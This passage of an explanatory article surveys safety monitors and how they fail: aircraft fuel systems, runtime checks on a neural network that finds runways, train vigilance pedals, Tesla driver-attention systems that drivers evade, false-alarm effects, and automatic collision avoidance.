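Littlewood and Rushby explain how several layers of protection failed. Two computers managed the fuel. They compared their condition, and the healthier one sent commands to the pumps. Both had known faults but still met the minimum standard for flight. One of the faults in the computer judged healthier stopped it from sending anything over the data connection, so the pumps never received the correct commands it had worked out.

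A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they were low. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it counted the silent fuel computer as working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms by relying on the fuel computers, which had more sensor data. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy fuel computer therefore disabled both the system and its monitor.

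More frequent tests of the low-fuel monitor probably wouldn't have helped, because the warning computer was designed to ignore it. The investigators recommended that the monitor's warning always reach the crew. Littlewood and Rushby instead propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. An alarm based on this could have alerted the crew much earlier in the flight, and they think false alarms would be rare.

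### Monitors for neural networks

A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image is harder to check than a fuel level, which engineers can measure directly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that a neural network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so engineers cannot rely on that score as a check.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were normal for a landing. The second checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and similar properties were within the range of the training images. The third compared signals inside the network with signals recorded when its output had been correct. The network made errors on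 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic images.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Signals inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 40 percent of the images. If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would be wrong on 20 percent of those it rejected, and the checks on aircraft position and image properties did hardly better than that. The network was still wrong on 18 percent of the images that all three monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. They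 chose simple methods to illustrate their framework, and they judged each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft could combine many images.

When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the network's error rate rose to 82 percent, and the check on image properties rejected every image. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that such a strict monitor makes a network safe but performs badly. The check on internal signals caught only about 6 percent of the errors, probably because the noise had disturbed those signals too. This is another common-cause failure, and one way to avoid it is to use outside information. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), for example, uses knowledge from other AI models to predict when a network will fail to detect a person.

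A better controller can also make its monitor less useful. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) found in simulated driving that extra training could make the controller safer but the whole vehicle less safe. Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors and its monitor catches 90. Training then removes 80 of the errors the monitor caught, but adds 5 that it misses. The controller makes only 25 dangerous errors after training, but 15 get past the monitor instead of 10.

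Engineers can change a controller without repeating the safety verification if the monitor blocks every dangerous command, as in the example of the car and the wall. If a monitor catches only some errors, its success rate depends on which errors the controller makes, so engineers need to test the monitor again with each new version of the controller.

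## Machines that watch the operator

Engineers can test a monitor that checks a machine by introducing a known fault for it to find. A monitor that checks a person is harder to test because nobody can see attention directly. The monitor has to measure something that usually goes with attention, such as pressure on a pedal or the direction of a driver's gaze, but people can keep pressing a pedal or looking at the road after they stop paying attention.

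### The pedal at Waterfall

Many trains have a dead-man's pedal or handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. On 31 January 2003 a train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station and, despite having a dead-man's pedal, kept accelerating until it overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, nearly twice the limit. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver soon after the train left the station, while it was at full power.

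The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Investigators asked three police officers of the driver's height and weight to act as unconscious drivers in a simulator, and repeated some of the tests on a real train. When the officers had both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs was enough to hold it down. One foot was enough if they crossed their legs, or if a knee or shoe caught under part of the cab.

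Measurements on this train and five others help to explain this. Pressing the pedal down took 84 to 96 newtons, but holding it down took only 39 to 54 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The specification set no minimum for the holding force, which determines whether a limp leg can keep the pedal down.

Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until an indicator light came on. These tests could reveal a broken pedal, but not that a pedal working as built could fail to detect an unconscious driver. According to Railway Gazette, however, a driving instructor had reported in 1988 that a driver's foot could wedge between a heater and the pedal, and three later safety reports confirmed the danger.

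Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately by wedging a flag handle between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled. Maintenance workers may have made some of them, so the marks do not show how many drivers wedged the pedal. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from using the controls, which gave them a reason to look for relief.

The railway also relied on the guard to stop the train if the driver collapsed, but the guard on this train did not intervene. Guards' training did not cover recognising and stopping a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers.

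### Answering an alerter half asleep

An alerter, or vigilance control, requires the driver to do something at intervals, so a weight on a pedal does not defeat it. If the driver does nothing, a light comes on, then an alarm sounds, and finally the brakes apply. Some alerters are task-linked, meaning that using the train's controls also counts as a response. The train at Waterfall had no alerter. A study for the official inquiry concluded that an alerter like those on some other trains in the state would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. But the investigators warned that a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest alerter applied the brakes. The *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) from ARTC, an Australian track operator, includes systems that combine a dead-man control with a task-linked alerter.

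Alerters detect collapsed drivers well, but drowsy drivers less well. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, studied a German device with a pedal that drivers must hold down and briefly release at regular intervals. If they don't release it, a lamp comes on after 30 seconds, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the train brakes at 35. The train also brakes if the driver releases the pedal for more than five seconds, so the device also works as a dead-man's pedal.

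Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, snored or let their heads drop, yet still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. The drivers said the task became second nature after several months. Most came to release the pedal once every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp would come on.

The researchers then put people in a dark, soundproof room for 160 minutes and recorded their brain activity while they worked the pedal with their eyes closed. In one published recording, a person whose brain activity fell to the level of light sleep kept releasing the pedal at intervals far shorter than 20 seconds and never received a warning. Recordings of individual releases show that the sleeper's brain became more active shortly before a release, so the person woke just enough to move a foot.

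These sample recordings are of people who had nothing else to do, so they show that someone can work the device between moments of sleep, but not how often train drivers do. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had also studied drivers at work and found that they developed a rhythm that let them operate the device correctly when their vigilance was low. In road experiments that Peter and colleagues describe, even untrained people operated a simulated version satisfactorily while their driving got worse.

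Two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, report that the crew passed signals at danger but kept acknowledging the alerter until a collision was inevitable. The alerter required a button press at least every 60 seconds, and Haworth and colleagues concluded that people could respond largely automatically. A device that required drivers to confirm the last signal they had passed would be harder to answer half asleep, but it would also give them more work.

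### How a car monitors its driver

A driver monitoring system starts with a sensor that records what the driver is doing. The simplest version measures the turning force on the steering wheel, so it may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, but it will register a knee that nudges the wheel. Some cars instead have wheels that detect touch.

Many newer cars have a camera that faces the driver. Software finds the driver's face in each image and estimates which way the head is turned. If the pupils are visible, it also estimates the direction of gaze and works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or a screen. It can also measure how far the eyelids cover the pupils.

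The software then compares the measurement with a threshold, such as a maximum time looking away. A shorter limit catches more lapses but produces more warnings when nothing is wrong. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car usually gives a mild warning first, then makes it harder to ignore. Eventually the car may slow down, stop or lock the driver out of the automation for a time.

*Finding windows of opportunity*, a month-long study of new Tesla drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, describes one such sequence. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by the force drivers applied to the steering wheel.

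| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands, a request to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light | Nothing | Keeps driving |
| 2 | Red hands and faster flashing | One short tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | Red hands and still faster flashing | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
| 4 | Large red hands in the centre of the screen | A continuous tone | Slows down and disables automatic steering for the rest of the trip |

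The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, though the car sometimes skipped stages. Drivers could end the warnings without looking at the road, by moving the wheel or turning a scroll button on it.

### How far a car travels during a glance

Camera systems measure something closer to attention, but they still allow long glances away from the road. EU rules that have applied to all new cars since July 2026 require a warning once a driver has looked down, for example at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. A car at 130 km/h travels about 126 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 83 metres.

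Euro NCAP's voluntary three-second limit for a single long glance would reduce the first distance to about 108 metres. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol also rewards cars that respond to signs of impairment or stop safely if the driver does not react.

These limits are the longest glances the rules allow before a warning, not glances that anyone considers safe. Even a shorter limit would not show whether drivers take in what they look at. A driver staring at the road while thinking about something else would pass a gaze check, and so would the pilots who looked straight at a false indication and said nothing.

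Hands on the wheel are even weaker evidence of attention. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published findings on 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reports that in many cases the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did not act to avoid the crash. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late to help them.

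### Do the measurements track attention?

Maislin and Powell, in *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue*, report a validation study that tested whether PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover most of the pupils, changes when attention does. Researchers kept people awake, gave them a standard laboratory test of reaction time, and counted how often they failed to respond promptly. PERCLOS was a reliable index of these lapses. This is a good reason to use it to detect sleepiness, at least when a camera can see the eyes clearly.

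PERCLOS may not detect inattention other than drowsiness. A well-rested driver who is daydreaming or reading messages can have wide-open eyes. The averaging that makes the measure stable can also hide a single dangerous moment. If someone closes their eyes for two seconds in an otherwise alert minute, PERCLOS for that minute is only about 3 percent, but at 120 km/h the car travels 67 metres while their eyes are closed.

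Mok, who writes about British trains, similarly criticizes alerters for detecting neither distraction nor microsleeps (very brief episodes of sleep). A validation result therefore applies to one kind of lapse, so a monitor meant to catch several needs a separate test for each.

### What drivers learn from reminders

An accurate monitor is useful only if it changes what drivers do. The 14 drivers in the Tesla study covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot in their month with the car and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Ninety-eight percent of the reminders never went beyond the silent first stage.

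| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the first sound, and lockouts became rare, so the system worked well if judged only by its escalated warnings. But around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. When a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than they had in the first week. They seem to have learned how long they could safely ignore the reminders rather than to watch the road.

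IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who warns against teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, lead author Alexandra Mueller says that attention reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure the new behaviour is more attentive.

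During silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking towards the road fell from 77 percent to 56 percent, mainly because they looked at the screen where the message appeared. Some of these drivers were already following the car's rule. In about half of the cases where the video showed their hands, they had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder.

The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study had no comparison group without reminders. Drivers' attention could have declined further without them, since people in other studies also became more distracted as they got used to automation. The study supports the claim that drivers adapt to reminders, but determining whether reminders make driving safer overall would require comparing how often drivers miss hazards with and without reminders.

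### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot reached a harsher conclusion. It found that the system did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention, and that its safeguards did not match the amount of control it took, according to a summary by Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). A news report copied in Tesla Club Sweden's *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes* mentions 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, killing 14 people. These counts show that the problem was serious, but calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven.

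In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to make sure drivers using Autopilot paid attention. The following April, NHTSA began looking into whether the recall had worked.

The IIHS study cannot show whether the recall worked, because its cars ran software from 2021 and 2022. A fall in escalated warnings after the recall would not prove that it worked either, since warnings also fell in the IIHS study while drivers looked away more. A better test would compare drivers using the old and new software over the same months and on the same roads, and measure where they looked and whether they responded to hazards.

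A Texas crash shows how little a record of compliance can prove about a driver's attention. According to subtitles of a news video on VoiceTube, the driver received 150 requests to put his hands on the wheel during a 45-minute drive, or one every 18 seconds on average, and complied with all of them. By the monitor's standard, he was paying enough attention to use Autopilot throughout.

### Drowsy drivers and Full Self-Driving

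Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also respond to traffic signals and change lanes. The version sold as FSD Supervised requires the driver to watch the road, and Tesla now checks this with the cabin camera as well as the steering wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla says both FSD and Autopilot need "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

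Some of Tesla's statements, however, have played down the need for drivers to pay attention. The Intercept (2023) reports that chief executive Elon Musk agreed when a user suggested on New Year's Eve 2022 that people with more than 10,000 miles on FSD should be able to turn off the steering reminder. In August 2025 Tesla or its representatives said that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, quoted this statement in a message to the company about a new feature that suggested FSD to drivers the car judged drowsy. One prompt read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Topka was concerned that the feature would encourage overreliance and promote FSD to people who might be unable to supervise it.

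The prompt may make a tired driver safer if they were going to continue anyway, because the car can keep its lane and brake. But it could also persuade drivers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped. If FSD halved the risk of each drowsy trip but the prompt more than doubled the number of those trips, crashes would increase, so comparing the risk per mile is not enough to tell whether the prompt improves safety.

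Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited statistics that they say prove FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Researchers interviewed by Reuters said Tesla's crash-rate comparison exaggerates the system's safety. Even a sound comparison would measure the safety of the car and its supervisor together, so it could not show that the car is safe when the supervisor is asleep.

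### Forty-three videos

In 2026 NBC News collected 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise not driving, 17 of them posted that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the drivers as asleep or distracted, but the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says all 43 were apparently asleep. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. Owners evaded the camera that monitors the driver with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner told NBC that he slept while Full Self-Driving (FSD) was driving, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

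Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary in September and requested answers by the end of the month. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the camera with sunglasses, hats or an obstruction, what data it had on inattention in crashes, and what findings would justify a recall. NHTSA was already examining 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, but that investigation concerns whether the system notices poor visibility and warns the driver in time. Even a timely warning would be much less useful to a driver who is asleep.

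The videos cannot show how often drivers sleep. Nobody knows how many sleeping drivers were filmed, how many of those films reached the internet, or how many NBC missed. The 43 videos represent 430 episodes if reporters find a video of one episode in 10, and 430,000 if they find a video of one in 10,000. Calculating a rate would also require the hours or miles driven with FSD.

Selection can also inflate the number. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television to attract attention. Some may be pretending to sleep, and an increase in videos could reflect a growing audience for them. Police cases are limited too, because officers find only the drivers they happen to notice. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes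 an Ottawa driver whom police charged in November 2026 after an officer saw him with his eyes closed and his hands off the wheel.

Videos of sleeping drivers are stronger evidence about the monitor than about drivers. One genuine recording of a driver sleeping for several minutes without a warning proves that the monitor can miss it. If the driver wore sunglasses or something obstructed the monitor's view, investigators could recreate those conditions in a controlled test and measure how often the monitor fails.

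### European approval

European regulators test a car before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. UN Regulation 171, which covers partial driving automation, requires the system to monitor the driver's engagement and warn a driver who stops paying attention. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under that regulation in April 2026.

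Popa reports that the assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests, as EU law allows.

The distance, about a million miles, is long enough to reveal common faults but too short to show much about fatal ones. At the American rate of roughly 12 deaths per billion miles, people driving normally would cover it about 80 times for each death. Approval therefore depends heavily on targeted tests and on how well the requirements anticipate what drivers will do. Outsiders cannot judge those tests, because the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024. If the Dutch tests missed a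 way to fool the camera, the other five countries have inherited the gap, much as two monitors built to the same specification can share a mistake.

### Privacy and blame

A camera that monitors a driver's face for attention might also reveal who was in the car, how they behaved and whether they seemed ill, which an insurer or employer could find useful. EU law limits this risk for the warning systems it requires in new cars. These systems must process the data within the car, delete it immediately afterwards and not share it with anyone.

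Deleting the images protects drivers but makes the monitor harder to check, because nobody can later compare its output with what the driver was doing. Investigators of the San Antonio crash could explain the driver's last glances only because his car had kept a record of them. A compromise would be to save a few seconds around a crash and let volunteers share longer recordings with researchers, as the drivers in road studies do.

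A log of ignored warnings also makes a crash look like the driver's fault, even if the manufacturer knew that many drivers would ignore them. Drivers who cover a camera and go to sleep should still be held responsible. But a manufacturer that sells a system requiring constant attention can foresee that ordinary people will sometimes fail to give it, and it can change the design more easily than millions of drivers can change their habits.

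American courts have not always left the responsibility with the driver. PBS reports that a court ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million to victims of a Florida crash involving Autopilot. Tesla said it would appeal. When a crash does not go to court, the public may learn much less about who or what failed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in partly redacted federal records.

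## Systems that watch both, and how people respond to their warnings

A camera pointed at the driver can show that they are looking away, but not that the car is about to hit something. A device that checks the car's controller can't show whether anyone is ready to take over. A system that monitors both the automation and the operator would detect some of the problems that each of these misses, but the operator then has to decide which of its warnings to believe.

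### The case for mutual monitoring

Wiener and Curry (1980) pointed out in *Flight-Deck Automation* that engineers can automate the control of an aircraft, the monitoring, both or neither. If they automate control, the pilot monitors the computer, and if they automate monitoring, by adding alarms, the computer monitors the pilot.

The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, monitors both pilot and autopilot. It responds to the aircraft's movement towards the ground, whichever of them is flying, so it doesn't have to measure the pilot's attention. Wiener and Curry report that collisions with terrain fell sharply after the US Congress required the system in 1974, although other safety improvements may have contributed. Pilots often complained about its false alarms.

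*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report by Billings (1991), made mutual monitoring a design principle. People and automated systems both fail in unpredictable ways, so each must be able to monitor the other. Each also needs information about what the other is trying to do. Wiener and Curry describe a crew in the southern hemisphere who entered their starting position as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the navigation computer detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back. A computer that compared the entry with the planned departure airport could have caught the mistake.

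Checking whether a pilot is paying attention is harder than checking whether a latitude is correct because, as Billings notes, a decision to do nothing looks the same as a failure to act. On a long flight, doing nothing may be the right choice for hours.

People often monitor real systems quite efficiently, and machine monitoring suits simple, low-level functions best, so machines need not do all the monitoring. Wiener and Curry thought people were clearly better than any automatic monitor at noticing that a colleague had collapsed or was behaving strangely. They thought pilots had trouble monitoring mainly because they had too many things to watch while doing other work. Adding alarms can make this worse, because one fault may set off many of them. The Boeing 747 of the time had 455 warnings and caution alerts.

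Cars now have sensors that watch the driver, but Barshi (2024) thinks manufacturers of air traffic control equipment are unlikely to add similar features. The article, *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, instead recommends systems that clearly show what they are doing and what they will do next, so that controllers know when to step in.

### Why a good monitor gives mostly false alarms

Suppose that a monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous states and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of safe checks. If one check in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 checks would produce these results on average:

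| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. Catching the one remaining dangerous state would hardly change this share, but reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent of safe checks would raise it to about 50 percent. Making the automation safer lowers it. If only one check in 10,000 is dangerous, about 1 percent of alarms are real, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

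An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. In the table, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. Responding is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than about 11 times the harm it causes, which is likely for an engine fire but perhaps not for a reading light. The operator still has to respond to about 11 alarms for each real one.

Designers often set low alarm thresholds because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "fail-safe approach" as the reason for the many false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces.

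A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for two positive checks in a row. If its errors were independent, it would still catch 98 percent of dangerous states, and about 91 percent of its alarms would be real. But a loose sensor may give the same wrong reading twice, and waiting for the second check takes time the operator may need.

Wiener and Curry describe two accidents that show why operators can't follow a simple rule about alarms. In 1976 a false stall warning went off as a DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, and their speed and pitch looked normal. They obeyed the warning anyway and abandoned the takeoff, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In 1978 a captain approaching Rochester, New York, continued to land despite three ground proximity alerts, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast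 and also ran off the end. Obeying the alerts would probably have prevented this accident.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may respond late to a real one, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They also distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

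Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pressed a key when a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and its safe range changed every 30 seconds. The gauge left that range in half of the 80 trials. Three groups had an aid that called out when it detected a failure, and the researchers told each group whether its aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

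| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Person's sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.0 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.6 | 0.9 seconds |

The students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms as real. Students whose aid missed failures caught nearly all of those failures themselves, and when their aid did sound an alarm, they responded as fast as students with a perfect aid.

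False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the theory. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But even then they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier drone simulation study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, used eye tracking and found a similar shift of attention towards the gauges.

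The students had good reason to check, because only 40 of the 72 alarms (56 percent) from the less trustworthy aid were real. Half of all trials contained a failure, so an alarm added little information. The groups were small, with eight people at most. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can make an aid worse than having no aid, but the effect may be larger or smaller where failures are rare.

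Professionals at work do not always show the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data surrounding 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these included real ones, or that controllers responded more slowly. Many had changed an aircraft's course before the alert, so a count of unanswered alerts would exaggerate the effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many of the alerts were very brief.

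Controllers can usually check an alert against the radar display, and in this study more than half of the alerts were real. The result might not hold where false alarms are much more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African control system as false.

Hospitals have some of the worst alarm problems. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* cites studies that found 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, of which 80 to 99.4 percent were false or required no action. If the highest figures applied to the same bed, an alarm would sound about every four minutes, and only about two a day would require action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that staff respond slowly to alarms, ignore them, silence them or switch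 them off.

The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 a mixture. These counts don't show how large the effects were. Nurses may also respond slowly for other reasons, such as being busy with another patient. But they often have to walk to the bed to check an alarm, so a false alarm takes them longer to check than it takes a controller who only has to look at a screen.

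According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that drivers obeyed collision warnings less when false alarms were common, while others found little difference. In one study, drivers who got false alarms did better in one respect than drivers with perfect alarms. They had learned to ignore the system, so they were less affected when it missed a hazard.

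Designers could reduce unnecessary alarms by accounting for what the operator already knows. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* considers using the operator's gaze to judge this. For example, the system might delay an alarm about a rising temperature if the operator has just looked at the reading. However, people can look straight at a fault without noticing it, so a system that treats a glance as proof of awareness could silence an alarm the operator needs.

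### Acting instead of warning

A monitor can avoid the cry-wolf effect by acting without waiting for the operator. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, does this. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. Only when the path is about to lose its safe margin above the ground does the system take control, fly the escape manoeuvre and return control to the pilot. It acts the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or busy, or whether the autopilot is flying.

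Because the system doesn't have to wait for a person, it can act later than a warning could. An aircraft diving at angle θ and speed v, and pulling out with an upward acceleration a, loses this much height:

height lost = (v²/a) × (1 − cos θ)

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 460 metres of height if it pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. If the pilot needs three seconds to hear a warning, understand it and start to pull up, the aircraft falls another 530 metres first. So the warning must come at about 990 metres, while a system that pulls up automatically can wait until just above 460. A pilot who planned to pull up at 700 metres would get a false alarm from the warning system, but the automatic system would not intervene.

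Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They aimed for the system to intervene in roughly the last second and a half before recovery became impossible. The pilot can override it.

By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the automatic recovery system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover, but the automatic system pulled the aircraft out. A warning could not have helped until the pilot woke up. In other cases, a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later without help, so the number of saves is partly a judgement. The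 count also doesn't show what share of potential crashes the system prevents.

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to cars. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with collision warnings alone had 27 percent fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle than cars without them, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking had 50 percent fewer. Drivers who choose safety equipment may be more careful than others, but that would affect both figures, so the gap between them suggests that automatic braking prevents some crashes that warnings alone do not.

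Braking for an obstacle is harder than avoiding a mountain, which doesn't move and is already on the map. The car has to recognise the obstacle from sensor data, and braking hard for something harmless can cause a collision from behind. If the monitor from the table controlled the brakes, its 999 false alarms would cause 999 unnecessary emergency stops. Manufacturers therefore limit when automatic braking activates, and it did not activate in either of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

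Some cars can also make a controlled stop if the driver does not respond to repeated warnings. The car slows down with its hazard lights on, and some models can move to the side of the road. This works for a driver who has collapsed, but not for one who keeps responding to the warnings while half asleep. It can leave a stationary car in a traffic lane, which is the kind of obstacle the BlueCruise cars hit. A controlled stop is much safer if the car can reach the hard shoulder.

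### Reliance on the monitor

Operators may take less care because they expect the monitor to catch their mistakes. Billings reports that pilots came to use altitude alerts and takeoff warnings as their main reminders, although these were meant as backups. The takeoff warning sounds if the crew tries to take off with the aircraft set up wrongly. It failed to sound before the crashes of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit in 1987 and a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas in 1988. Both crews had apparently skipped the check that the warning was meant to back up.

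Relying on a warning system doesn't necessarily cancel its benefit. Suppose that crews without a system set the flaps wrongly on one takeoff in 10,000, and that a new system misses one such mistake in 100. If the crews stay as careful as before, a mistake goes undetected once in a million takeoffs. If they come to rely on the warning and make ten times as many mistakes, one goes undetected every 100,000 takeoffs. That is ten times the rate the designers expected, but a tenth of the rate without the system. The system would make takeoffs less safe only if crews made more than 100 times as many mistakes as before. An airline that recorded every warning could see warnings becoming more frequent long before then.

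### Who should have the final say

A monitor that acts can overrule the operator, and Billings wanted strict limits on this. Some engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle if it turned too fast, even if no other engine was running. Billings thought pilots should be able to exceed an aircraft's normal limits in an emergency, and cited the crew of a large airliner who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. He favoured "soft limits", which discourage a dangerous manoeuvre but let the pilot carry it out.

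HindSight (2014), an air traffic control magazine, says Billings also came across systems that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious to them. Billings considered this unsafe and unethical. A hidden limit also undermines mutual monitoring, because controllers can't check a restriction they don't know about.

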